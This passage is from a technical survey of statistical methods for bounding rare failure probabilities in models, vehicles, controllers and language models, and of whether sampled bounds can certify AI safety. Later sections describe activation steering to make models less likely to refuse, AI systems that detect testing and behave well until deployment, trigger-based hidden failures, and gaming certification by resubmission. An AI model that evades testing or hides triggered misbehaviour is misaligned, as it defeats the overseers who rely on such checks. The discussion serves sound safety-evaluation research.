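The credible bands are not sound, because at best they have the stated coverage on average over functions drawn from the prior. In the epidemic model, 4.7% of the reference estimates across all values of θ fell outside the 95% bands, close to the expected 5%. But where the probability changed steeply, the fitted surface was too low, because the prior assumes that the function varies equally quickly everywhere.

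Rare failures make this worse. Suppose the dangerous 1% of values in the earlier example form one short interval of a single parameter's range. A grid of 46 evenly spaced points has gaps of 2.2% of the range, so it misses the interval more often than not. Even if a point falls inside, ten runs there have a 90% chance of containing no failure. Without an observed failure, the data, the surface and its bands are the same as if p(θ) were 0 everywhere. Smoothness doesn't exclude such an interval, because a smooth function can rise steeply.

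Later work has mainly extended the method to more parameters. The original version's computation grows with the cube of the number of grid points. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) reduces it by summarising the data at fewer points. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking*, choose those points during fitting and process the data in small batches. They also tried replacing the Gaussian process with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. The new methods handled 20 parameters, while the original ran out of memory above four.

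The new bands differed in reliability. The Gaussian process gave bands about 0.03 wide, which overlapped the confidence interval from a much larger simulation around 60% of the time. The network's bands were about 0.1 wide and overlapped that interval around 95% of the time. The paper states that such bands offer "no guarantees per se", because they depend on the prior and on approximate inference.

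To get a guarantee, Bortolussi and colleagues add a conformal correction. They simulate the model at a new random sample of θ values, divide each prediction error by the fit's predicted uncertainty at that θ, and rescale the bands to cover 95% of these errors. The rescaled bands then cover at least 95% of new values of θ drawn from the same distribution, on average over repetitions of the procedure. The guarantee doesn't apply to each θ separately, so the bands may miss the dangerous values every time. The errors are also measured against simulated estimates of p(θ), which have errors of their own. With 500 runs at each θ, allowing for the errors in these estimates widens the bands by a further 0.06, which is far too much for rare failures, and lowers the guaranteed coverage to 90%.

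### The scenario approach

The scenario approach bounds the share of θ for which a result fails, with no assumption about the shape of p(θ). In its simplest form, the analyst draws N values of θ independently, computes p(θ) exactly for each with a probabilistic model checker, and reports the largest. If s is the share of θ that may exceed the reported value, the statement is valid at confidence 1 − δ once

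(1 − s)^N ≤ δ.

This is the failure-free formula applied to values of θ instead of runs, and it is also Wilks's bound on a quantile. With s = 1% and 95% confidence, N is 299. N doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has, although computing each p(θ) takes longer for larger models.

In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to a drone that has to cross a valley without hitting obstacles. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters that describe the weather. They sampled 5,000 weather conditions and checked whether each allowed a route with at least a 90% chance of safe arrival. When all conditions were equally likely, they concluded with 99.99% confidence that such a route exists on at least 90.6% of days. When the wind was more likely to blow in one direction, this lower bound fell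 to about 77%.

This result has two levels of error besides the drone's 10% chance of failure. There is a 0.01% chance that the sampled days were misleading. Even if they were not, the requirement may fail on up to 9.4% of days, and the bound does not limit the chance of failure on those days. The guaranteed chance of safe arrival on a random day is therefore only 0.906 × 0.9, or about 82%.

In general, if at most a share s of values have p(θ) above u, the average failure probability can be as high as s + (1 − s)u. Bishop and colleagues' formula for a test that may be worthless has the same form. To bound the average at one in a million this way, s must also be below one in a million, and establishing that takes at least 3 million values of θ.

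For a threshold fixed in advance, Badings and colleagues allow some sampled values to violate the requirement. They correct the bounds that an earlier version, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019), gave for this case. The new formula is sound but looser than necessary, because it divides δ by N. If two of ten sampled values violate the requirement, the formula gives 90% confidence that at least 39% of all values satisfy it. Clopper–Pearson gives 55%, and it applies directly because each sampled θ either violates the requirement or doesn't.

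The drone's controller chooses a route based on the day's weather. If it has to use the same policy every day, the drone may be safe on fewer days. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds a single policy and bounds the probability that the policy meets the requirement for a new θ.

### Bounds on curves and surfaces

Scenario theory is more useful when the analyst uses the samples to choose the statement to be guaranteed. In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates*, Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2022) compute a curve for each sampled θ showing how the probability of an event grows with the time limit. They then fit a band around the curves, balancing its width against the distance of any curves left outside. The guarantee weakens as more curves are left outside the band or are needed to determine its edges. In an epidemic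 example with 100 curves and 99% confidence, the probability that a new curve would lie inside the band was at least 79.4% for a wide band and at least 7.5% for a narrow one.

Treating the whole curve at once gives a much stronger guarantee than bounding each quantity separately and combining the results. On a benchmark with 25 quantities and 100 samples, the joint method guaranteed 84.8%, compared with 4.5% for the separate bounds.

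*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a polynomial to p(θ) instead. A linear program chooses the coefficients that minimise the largest error at the sampled values. The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the error is no larger than this for all but a chosen share of θ. If that share is 1%, a polynomial equal to 0 everywhere satisfies the guarantee in the example where 1% of values have p(θ) = 0.01. The polynomial's maximum therefore does not bound the largest p(θ).

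### When each p(θ) is simulated

If the model is too large for exact calculation, the analyst has to test each sampled θ by simulation, and some of the test results will be wrong. Suppose the analyst wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of values have p(θ) of 0.001 or more. They draw N values and do 2,996 runs at each, so a dangerous value passes at most 5% of the time. If more than 1% of values are dangerous, each draw has more than a 0.95% chance of failing its test, so the chance that all N pass is below (1 − 0.0095)^N. This is under 5% once N reaches 314. The procedure takes about 940,000 runs, or 940 million if the threshold is one in a million.

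A system must be far safer than the target to pass. If p(θ) were 10^-5 everywhere, a hundredth of the threshold, the 940,000 runs would still contain about nine failures on average. In practice the analyst would do more runs at each θ, or decide beforehand how many values of θ may fail.

Drawing a new θ for each run can sometimes prove the same claim with less simulation. About 300,000 such runs without a failure put the average p(θ) below 10^-5, and by Markov's inequality at most 1% of θ values then have p(θ) ≥ 0.001. This can work only if the average is that low. If 0.5% of values have p(θ) = 0.01, the claim is true but the average is 5 × 10^-5, so proving it requires repeated runs at the same θ.

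Badings and colleagues analyse large models by exploring only the most probable states and counting the rest first as safe and then as failures. The resulting intervals are certain to contain p(θ), unlike confidence intervals, but the method has to assume the worst about which samples determine the band's edges. On a railway-crossing model, the guaranteed share fell to 2.1%. Refining 31 of the 100 intervals raised it to 74.7%. Chi and colleagues combine their polynomial fit with statistical model checking so that the fit can be used on models whose internal structure is unknown.

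The sampled environments may be unknown, as when engineers observe several sites but can't measure their transition probabilities. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) learn a range for each probability at each site. They then derive a single guarantee for a policy at a new site that accounts for both the learning error and the error from having seen only some sites.

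### Interval and robust models

Sampling values of θ can't put an upper bound on the failure probability at the worst θ, because the worst values may be too rare to appear. An interval Markov model gives each transition probability as a range, and a solver finds the highest failure probability possible within those ranges. The analyst doesn't need a distribution over θ. Kueffner and colleagues do this kind of calculation with ranges learned from data.

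For the example walk with an upward chance between 0.3 and 0.4, the bound is 1.5 × 10^-4. This is also the true worst case, because 0.4 is the most dangerous value at every position. The bound exceeds the true worst case when one parameter has opposite effects in different states, because the solver chooses a value for each state separately.

Suppose a drone crashes only if gusts push it north at ten points on its route and south at ten others. Each gust blows north with probability θ and south with probability 1 − θ, where θ is between 0.1 and 0.9 and stays the same for the whole flight. Then

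p(θ) = [θ(1 − θ)]^10,

which is at most 4^-10, or about one in a million, at θ = 0.5. An interval model allows a 0.9 chance of a northward gust at the first ten points and a 0.9 chance of a southward gust at the others. Its bound is 0.9^20, or 12%. That would be the right answer if the wind could change between points. Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti draw the same distinction between a fixed but unknown parameter and one that may change after every jump.

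Dividing the range of θ reduces the pessimism. With eight ranges of width 0.1, the ranges next to 0.5 give the highest bound, (0.5 × 0.6)^10, or 5.9 × 10^-6, which is only about six times the true maximum. But ten parameters with eight ranges each produce more than a billion combinations. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues report that one established method of this kind can't handle more than tens of parameters, while their sampled drone model has 900.

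*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends the checking of whole parameter regions to models that combine random waiting times with choices. It replaces the parameters with moves in a stochastic game. Adding parameters to one benchmark increased the checking time only slightly, but the number of extra subregions grows exponentially with the number of auxiliary variables.

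An optimisation program can also search for the worst θ directly. Chi and colleagues use DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter space into boxes and concentrates on the most promising ones. On 2,997 benchmarks, DIRECT solved fewer cases than their sampling-based optimiser, but where both succeeded it was usually faster and often found slightly better values. The highest p(θ) found is only a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound also requires a limit on how steeply p(θ) can change between the points tried, which the smoothness theorem doesn't provide.

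## Measured rare failures of vehicles, controllers and language models

Researchers can rarely calculate a neural network's failure probability from its weights, but they can estimate it by running the network as often as time allows. They have done this for driving software, simulated robots and language models. The estimates range from about one in a hundred to below one in a billion, and few come with a sound confidence interval.

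### Simulated driving and flight

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues assume a known probability distribution for the simulated conditions and a score for how safe each run was. A run fails if its score is at or below a threshold. Their method resembles subset simulation but replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. Each stage multiplies a condition's probability density by e^(−βd), where d is how far the run's score is above the threshold, or 0 if the run fails. Raising β in steps from 0 moves the samples towards failure. To estimate the failure probability, the method multiplies together the ratios of each stage's total weight to the previous stage's, then multiplies the result by the share of final samples that fail.

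Sinha and colleagues used the method to compare two learned approaches to autonomous navigation, among other tests. The samples come from Markov chains, so the simple binomial intervals don't apply, and the error guarantee for each ratio holds only in the limit of many samples. They also point out that the method can, by definition, find only failures within the assumed distribution.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that independent testers estimate a car's crash rate in simulated traffic built from recordings of real driving. Crude simulation could take billions of miles, so they use importance sampling to make dangerous situations more common. They change only how the other vehicles behave. The tested car responds to a given situation the same way with and without this change, so its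 own probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio, and testers can treat its software as a black box.

Whoever chooses the alteration still has to anticipate what will make an unknown car crash. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a car sometimes crashes in ordinary traffic, making other drivers more aggressive may not make those crashes more common in the simulation. The alteration would then miss a route to failure, as in the four-component system. Liu and colleagues add a separate test of basic driving skills in set scenarios, which can reveal such a weakness but doesn't measure how often it causes a crash.

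Crude simulation avoids this risk if the simulator is fast enough. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports roughly 770 million runs of a car crossing a simulated intersection with another vehicle, which took three weeks on a computer cluster. The starting distances, starting speeds and noise in the car's sensors were random. The last column gives Clopper–Pearson intervals calculated from the published counts.

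| Scenario | Runs | Failures | Estimated p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 7.6 × 10^-4 | 7.2 to 7.9 × 10^-4 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 9.2 × 10^-5 | 8.7 to 9.8 × 10^-5 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 2.0 to 2.3 × 10^-5 |
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10^-6 | 1.37 to 1.55 × 10^-6 |

These intervals are sound if the number of runs was fixed in advance. Three of the counts are just above 1,000, so the simulations may have continued until they reached a target number of failures, but the exact intervals for that design are almost the same. The probabilities describe the simulator more than any real car, because the researchers chose the sensor noise to produce a reasonable failure rate. The car also followed a standard formula for keeping its distance, according to *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based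 Failure Samplers* (2025), which describes the same simulations. The learned part was a neural network that generates examples of failures, and the crude runs supplied actual failures for comparison.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) compares importance sampling with a binomial bound from crude simulation. In one example, a car must brake to avoid hitting the car in front within ten seconds. The method first learns which starting conditions lead to failure, then concentrates its samples there. Over n runs, its error shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial method, so reducing the error tenfold took about ten times as many runs instead of a hundred. But the reference failure probability was 0.00845, which is easy to measure by crude simulation. In a second example, with a quadrotor drone, the learned region missed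 some failures.

For aircraft, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a fast statistical model to the results of a slow simulator and use it to choose the next simulations. As with smoothed model checking, the result depends on how well the fitted model represents regions that haven't been simulated. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers failure probability estimation alongside methods that search for individual failures and methods that prove there are none. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) applied some of its algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors can mislead the controller meant to keep them apart.

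### Learned controllers with a statistical check

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, combine the search for a controller with a statistical check of the result. Their controllers are neural networks that move simulated robots, including a humanoid that has to run without falling. A scenario consists of a random starting state and, in some experiments, random noise in the sensors and motors. A controller fails a scenario if it breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated total reward. The algorithm repeats three steps:

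1. Search for a controller that succeeds on a small set of scenarios.
2. Test it on new random scenarios.
3. If any test fails, add the failed scenarios to the set and return to step 1. Otherwise, return the controller.

If a controller's failure probability exceeds ε, it has at most a probability δ of completing the test without a failure. With ε and δ both at 1%, 459 failure-free runs are enough to establish this for one controller. The theorem behind step 2 reverses the condition, as Younes and Simmons did, and states that if the check finds no failure, then the failure probability is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

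The algorithm may check many controllers before one passes, but the proof applies the theorem only to the last check. If ten unacceptable controllers each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 9.6%. The published results are probably still sound, because Curcio and colleagues report that each required well over 1,000 consecutive successes. A controller that fails more than 1% of scenarios has less than a 0.005% chance of succeeding 1,000 times in a row. The chance that any such controller passes therefore stays below 1% for up to about 230 checks.

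The humanoid controller passed with a guaranteed reward of 12,240, higher than the published average rewards of the learning algorithms in the comparison. Curcio and colleagues write that it never falls, whatever its starting state, but their certificate allows for failure in up to 1% of scenarios. They also tested 25 ready-made controllers from a public collection for safety alone, and 19 failed. One unsafe run was enough to fail, so some of the 19 may have had failure probabilities well below 1%. A controller with a failure probability of 0.1%, for example, would fail a 1,000-run check 63% of the time.

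The method uses crude simulation, so it gives no speed-up over it. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one. Other algorithms took 5 to 20 hours with one graphics processor but gave no guarantee. Reducing ε to one in a million would require 4.6 million failure-free runs for a single check at the same δ.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

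In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a language model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They tested small models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code. Each model always chose its highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. They used about 4.3 billion crude samples to get reference probabilities, selected target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs.

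One of their importance sampling methods multiplies the probability of each possible input token by e^(s/T), where s estimates how much that token raises the target's score and T sets how strongly the probabilities change. A second method changes the input one token at a time in a Markov chain, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The second method did better on the larger models and the first on the smaller ones.

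Both methods return zero unless they find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, the numbers from which its last layer calculates the scores. They split each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, so n recorded sets produced n² artificial ones. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, in which case some combinations are more or less common than they should be.

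Importance sampling was more accurate than this extrapolation in their comparison, and both beat crude simulation with the same number of runs. The comparison first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities, which also removed any estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, and the extrapolation tended to overestimate them. The smallest reference probabilities are also uncertain, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of an event with probability 10^-9.

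Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to the activations. Their score is the target token's lead over the best other token, which is negative when the target is behind, and the target becomes the top token when the score reaches zero. Their estimates were centred closer to the reference than those from the extrapolation, but varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how errors were penalised. The extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, because it usually overestimated.

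The method draws samples from a distribution fitted to recorded activations, so it estimates the target's probability under that distribution. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the tails of the fitted distribution, and more samples would not correct them. Neither study gives a sound interval for its fast estimates.

### Rare answers to a fixed question

Deployed language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by its probability, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose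 tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

They altered the language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. Each token contributes one factor to an answer's weight. They used the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the alteration, how many tokens it lasts, and how much of the original model's probability to mix in at each token.

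The estimates largely agreed with those from 10,000 crude samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^-4. The comparison left out requests for which the crude estimate was zero, and 10,000 crude samples are too few to check estimates far below 10^-4. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12, but 10,000 crude samples without a harmful answer would only show that the chance is below 3 × 10^-4.

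Mixing in the original model one token at a time limits the weights too loosely to be useful. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token can at most double the weight, but 20 altered tokens can still multiply it by about a million. The altered model may also make one kind of harmful answer more common and leave another as rare as before. The estimates are unbiased, but for these reasons they have no sound upper bound, and the judge's mistakes add an error that more sampling can't reduce.

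### Extrapolating from extreme values

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before release and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst tested queries to forecast how bad the worst later ones will be. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. This probability can be positive even if the behaviour never appears during testing.

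Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel for the transformed score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is now the elicitation probability. In the tail,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous size, and the line implies that it shrinks by the same ratio with every further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%.

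They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed exactly from a single run of the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this quantity, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

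The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with at most 5% for a valid 95% upper bound. No method can produce such a bound by extending a line past its data. Suppose one query in 20,000 contains a phrase that makes the harmful answer certain. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores are unaffected by the phrase. But 90,000 later queries have a 99% chance of containing at least one.

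Without an assumption about the tail, the rule of three gives a much weaker result from those 1,000 queries. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of queries have an elicitation probability above the highest one observed. Among 90,000 queries that could be 270, and the bound doesn't limit how dangerous they are. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts and assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Bai and Lam note that extreme-value methods also depend on delicate settings, which makes their uncertainty hard to quantify.

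Angell and colleagues combined their importance sampling with a similar forecast. They had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries. They used 30% of these to predict the worst of the rest, and the predictions agreed well with the results. But they split the queries at random, so different wordings of the same requests appeared in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

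### Simulated surroundings and sampled inputs

In a driving simulation, other road users react to the car, and their reactions determine what it faces next. Each run ends in a crash or a safe arrival, so the crash rate is a probability of harm, but only in the simulated traffic. It can be wrong for real roads if real drivers behave differently from the simulated ones.

The language-model studies sample an input or an answer and stop once the model has responded. For a fixed question, the calculation uses the real model and its exact token probabilities, so it needs no simulated environment. But it measures the probability of harmful text, not of actual harm, which depends on what the reader does next.

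An average over questions also depends on which questions people ask. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request with probability 1.3 × 10^-7, and to the most dangerous of 25 rewordings of that request with probability 0.28. If one user in a thousand chose that rewording and the rest kept the original, the average probability would rise about 2,000-fold.

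When a model acts over many steps, its actions change its later inputs, so sampling only the first input is not enough. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user's replies. The estimate would then hold only for users who respond as the simulated ones do.

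## Whether sampled bounds count as guarantees for AI systems

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 other researchers proposed that highly capable AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They called the approach guaranteed-safe AI. Their formal definition would allow a bound from simulated runs, but it is unclear where such a bound would fall on their scale for ranking verification methods.

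### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal pairs the AI with three other components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the rest of the car, and the specification would be a set of traffic and safety rules. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only if they pass the check.

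Formally, the specification gives each pair of AI policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, which can be the probability of avoiding failure. The verifier is an algorithm, possibly randomized, that calculates or estimates this number. The AI qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Statistical model checking fits this definition, because the policy and the world model together form a stochastic model and the verifier returns a confidence limit on its failure probability. The definition would even admit an unsound limit, because it doesn't require the verifier to be right with any particular probability.

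A sampled bound is straightforward only when the world model gives a single distribution for each next state. The definition also allows a set of possible distributions, for example when nobody can say how likely a person is to react in a certain way. The guarantee must then hold for every choice from the set and, as with a Markov decision process, there are usually far too many combinations of choices to simulate each one. Three possible behaviours at each of 20 steps already give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, fixed sequences.

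### Where a sampled bound falls on the scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and ask for level 8, 9 or 10. Levels 0 to 2 run from no quantitative guarantee to standardised tests, and levels 4 and 5 are automated searches for failures. The others are:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 3 | Tests built from a template that a program fills in at random |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
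| 7 | The same, with a search guided by the AI's internal states |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound, so that the true failure probability is no higher than the stated value |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Statistical model checking works like level 3, in that a program draws random situations and records what happens. But level 3 includes no bound, so the finite-sample guarantee is closer to level 8. After n runs without a failure, the probability that a run fails is at most 3/n, at 95% confidence. However, level 8 measures how much of the state space the verifier has covered, and a sampled bound can be valid even if the simulator has visited almost none of it. Level 8 also includes the guided search of level 7, which crude simulation lacks.

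Level 9 is stricter than statistical soundness. A sound statistical method can be wrong in a share δ of repetitions, while a level 9 bound is always correct for the given world model. For the example walk, H(i) = 2^(i−20), the function that earlier fixed the weights in importance sampling, also gives a bound of this kind. From any position between 0 and 20, the average of H after one step is

(1/3) × 2^(i−19) + (2/3) × 2^(i−21) = 2^(i−20),

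which is H(i) again. The average of H at the end of a run is therefore its starting value, H(1) = 2^-19. Since H is 1 at failure and never negative, p can't exceed 2^-19, or 1.9 × 10^-6. This is twice the true value, and it takes three lines of algebra and no runs. Sampling becomes attractive when the system is too complicated for anyone to find such a function.

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, distinguishes three kinds of proof in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The first shows that a statement is true or false. The second gives a sound bound on a probability, which she places at levels 8 and 9. The third shows that an estimate will become correct with enough computation, which she places at levels 6 and 7 because any particular estimate may have missed a region of failures. A sampled bound is valid after a finite number of runs, unlike the third kind, but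 only with confidence 1 − δ, unlike the second, so it fits none of the three.

Martinez Suñe, commenting on a critique of the proposal, reads the scale more broadly, so that a procedure that calculates a bound with a known rate of convergence also counts as guaranteed verification. The Okamoto–Hoeffding bound might qualify, since its rate is known. The thesis published in May 2026, which now guides the main research programme in this area, has no numbered scale and doesn't settle the question.

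### What certification implies for one system

One argument for accepting sampled bounds is that making δ very small takes relatively little extra simulation. With δ at one in a billion, an unlucky sample is probably less likely than a mistake in the specification. The proposal also allows nonzero failure probabilities, so requiring certainty about the bound but not the outcome needs some justification.

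A sampled certificate can be auditable too. The developer can publish the simulator, the random seed and the results so that anyone can replay the runs, and a proof assistant can check the theorem behind the confidence limit. But a developer who chooses the seed can keep trying seeds until one produces no failures. With δ = 0.05, this takes about 20 attempts on average for a system with p = u. The regulator should therefore draw the seed after the developer has submitted the system. Alternatively, δ can be made small enough to cover every possible seed. There are 1.8 × 10^19 seeds of 64 bits, and if each behaves like a fresh random draw, dividing δ = 0.05 among all of them takes only 16 times as many runs.

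The certificate also limits the risk from a single use. Suppose the system has true failure probability p, and its next use is independent of the test. The probability that it is certified and then fails is

P(certified) × p.

The probability that a system is certified and then fails on a new run is its failure probability p multiplied by the probability that the test certifies it. If p ≤ u, this product is at most u. If p > u, a sound test certifies the system with probability at most δ, so the product is at most δ. The product therefore never exceeds max(u, δ). Setting both u and δ to one in a million limits it to one in a million, which requires 13.8 million failure-free runs.

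For the failure-free test, this limit is very conservative. The exact probability that a system passes all n runs and then fails on the next is (1 − p)^n × p, which peaks at about 0.37/n when p is about 1/n. With u = 10^-6 and δ = 0.05, the test takes 3.0 million runs, and this probability is at most 1.2 × 10^-7 for any p. It is small even with a δ of 5% because a system dangerous enough to fail soon after the test would probably have failed during it.

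This protection disappears as use grows. Over m uses, the probability of certification followed by at least one failure is (1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m]. After the same test of 3.0 million runs, it can be as high as:

| Uses after certification | Highest chance of passing and then failing at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% |
| 300,000 | 3.5% |
| 3 million | 25% |
| 3 billion | 99% |

The most dangerous value of p in the third row is 2.3 × 10^-7, which meets the target of one failure in a million uses. The test is working as designed in this case, but that target is too weak for a system with millions of uses if a single failure would be catastrophic.

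### Base rates among certified systems

The max(u, δ) limit includes cases where the system is rejected and can do no harm, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a system that has already passed. Suppose developers submit 10,000 systems, of which 9,900 have p just above u. With δ = 0.05, up to 495 of these pass. If 90% of the 100 good systems also pass, up to 495 of the 585 certified systems, or 85%, have p above u.

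How serious this is depends on how far the systems' failure probability p exceeds the target u. A system with p = 2u has a 0.25% chance of passing the failure-free test. If all 9,900 systems had p = 2u, about 25 would pass and make up 22% of those certified. At p = 10u, the chance of passing is about one in 10^13. The test is therefore good at removing very dangerous systems, even when most of the systems it certifies narrowly miss the target.

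A smaller δ reduces the share of certified systems that exceed u. With δ at one in a million, that share would be only about one in 9,000 if 90% of the good systems still passed. But for 90% of them to pass a test this strict, with no failures allowed, they would have to be about 130 times safer than the target, compared with 28 times at δ = 0.05. For a new kind of AI, the real share is unknown because nobody knows how many submitted systems are good.

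### Submitting until something passes

AI developers can easily produce variants of a system, so a regulator should expect many submissions. Each test adds another chance of a wrong pass, as with the repeated checks in *SMC-ES*. At δ = 0.05, a system with p just above u has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests with fresh runs, and a 90% chance of passing at least one of 45. Submitting slightly different versions has the same effect.

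Reusing published runs is worse, because a developer can adjust the system until it handles those particular runs, or an optimisation program can do so without anyone intending it. In the extreme case, a system that stores the correct response to each of 3 million test situations will pass every time, whatever its failure probability elsewhere. The confidence level applies only if the developer finalised the system before the regulator drew the runs.

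Testing each submission on fresh runs and applying the union bound restores the guarantee. If the regulator allows K submissions and tests each at δ/K, the chance that any unacceptable system passes is at most δ. Each failure-free test then needs ln(K/δ)/u runs. At δ = 0.05, allowing a thousand submissions makes each test 3.3 times as long as a test for a single submission, and allowing a million makes it 5.6 times as long. If the number of submissions is unknown, the regulator can test the i-th at δ/(i(i + 1)), because these values sum to δ over all i. The thousandth test is then also 5.6 times as long. Unacceptable systems usually take less computation than a full test, since the regulator can stop at the first failure.

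Only official submissions count towards K. Private testing with other runs doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can't reveal which runs the regulator will draw.

The regulator can reuse one secret set of runs if developers learn only that a submission failed. Until something passes, every answer is the same, so the results can't guide the choice of the next system. The K candidates are therefore effectively fixed in advance, and the union bound covers them. Telling a developer which run failed would break this argument, although developers often need that information to fix the problem.

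### Systems that behave differently under test

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical tests can't give enough assurance for safety-critical AI, because testers can't try every input or foresee every setting. Adversaries may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive system might detect that it is being tested and behave well until deployment. These objections apply to different degrees to runs inside a world model.

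The impossibility of trying every input is the least serious of the three problems here. A sampled bound covers untried inputs by limiting their total probability, which is enough if the inputs in actual use follow the model's distribution.

A bound estimated from simulated runs applies to a deployed system only if inputs occur with the probabilities the model assigns them, and an adversary can violate that condition. If a harmful input has probability 10^-12 in the model, a simulation will almost never include it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The world model then has to allow any input the attacker could choose instead of assigning probabilities to those choices, and sampling can't cover them all.

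If an AI system can tell that it is being tested, the simulation doesn't match the real world closely enough. Suppose a controller is safe unless its clock shows a date after 2030, and every simulated run takes place in 2026. Three billion runs without a failure would provide no evidence about how the controller behaves in 2031. A formal proof based on the same world model would also miss the failure, because that model doesn't include dates after 2030.

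Once the model allows the signal to occur, a proof has to cover every possible date or sensor reading, however improbable, but a simulation may still miss the one that triggers the failure. If the controller fails only when a particular 64-bit number appears in its sensor data, and the model draws such numbers at random, the chance that 3 million runs include that number is about 1.6 × 10^-13.

Checking a fixed output instead of the AI itself removes this problem, because a construction schedule or a list of valve settings can't detect a test and behave differently. Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, favours this arrangement in a comment on Ammann's essay. An untrusted AI supplies a solution and a proof, and a simple "gatekeeper" checks the proof before the solution can affect anything.

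An AI that searches for outputs with low simulated risk will tend to find the places where the simulator is wrong. If one plan in a thousand is unsafe but has low simulated risk, a search through a million plans will include about a thousand of them. More runs per plan would not correct these errors, because every run uses the same flawed model.

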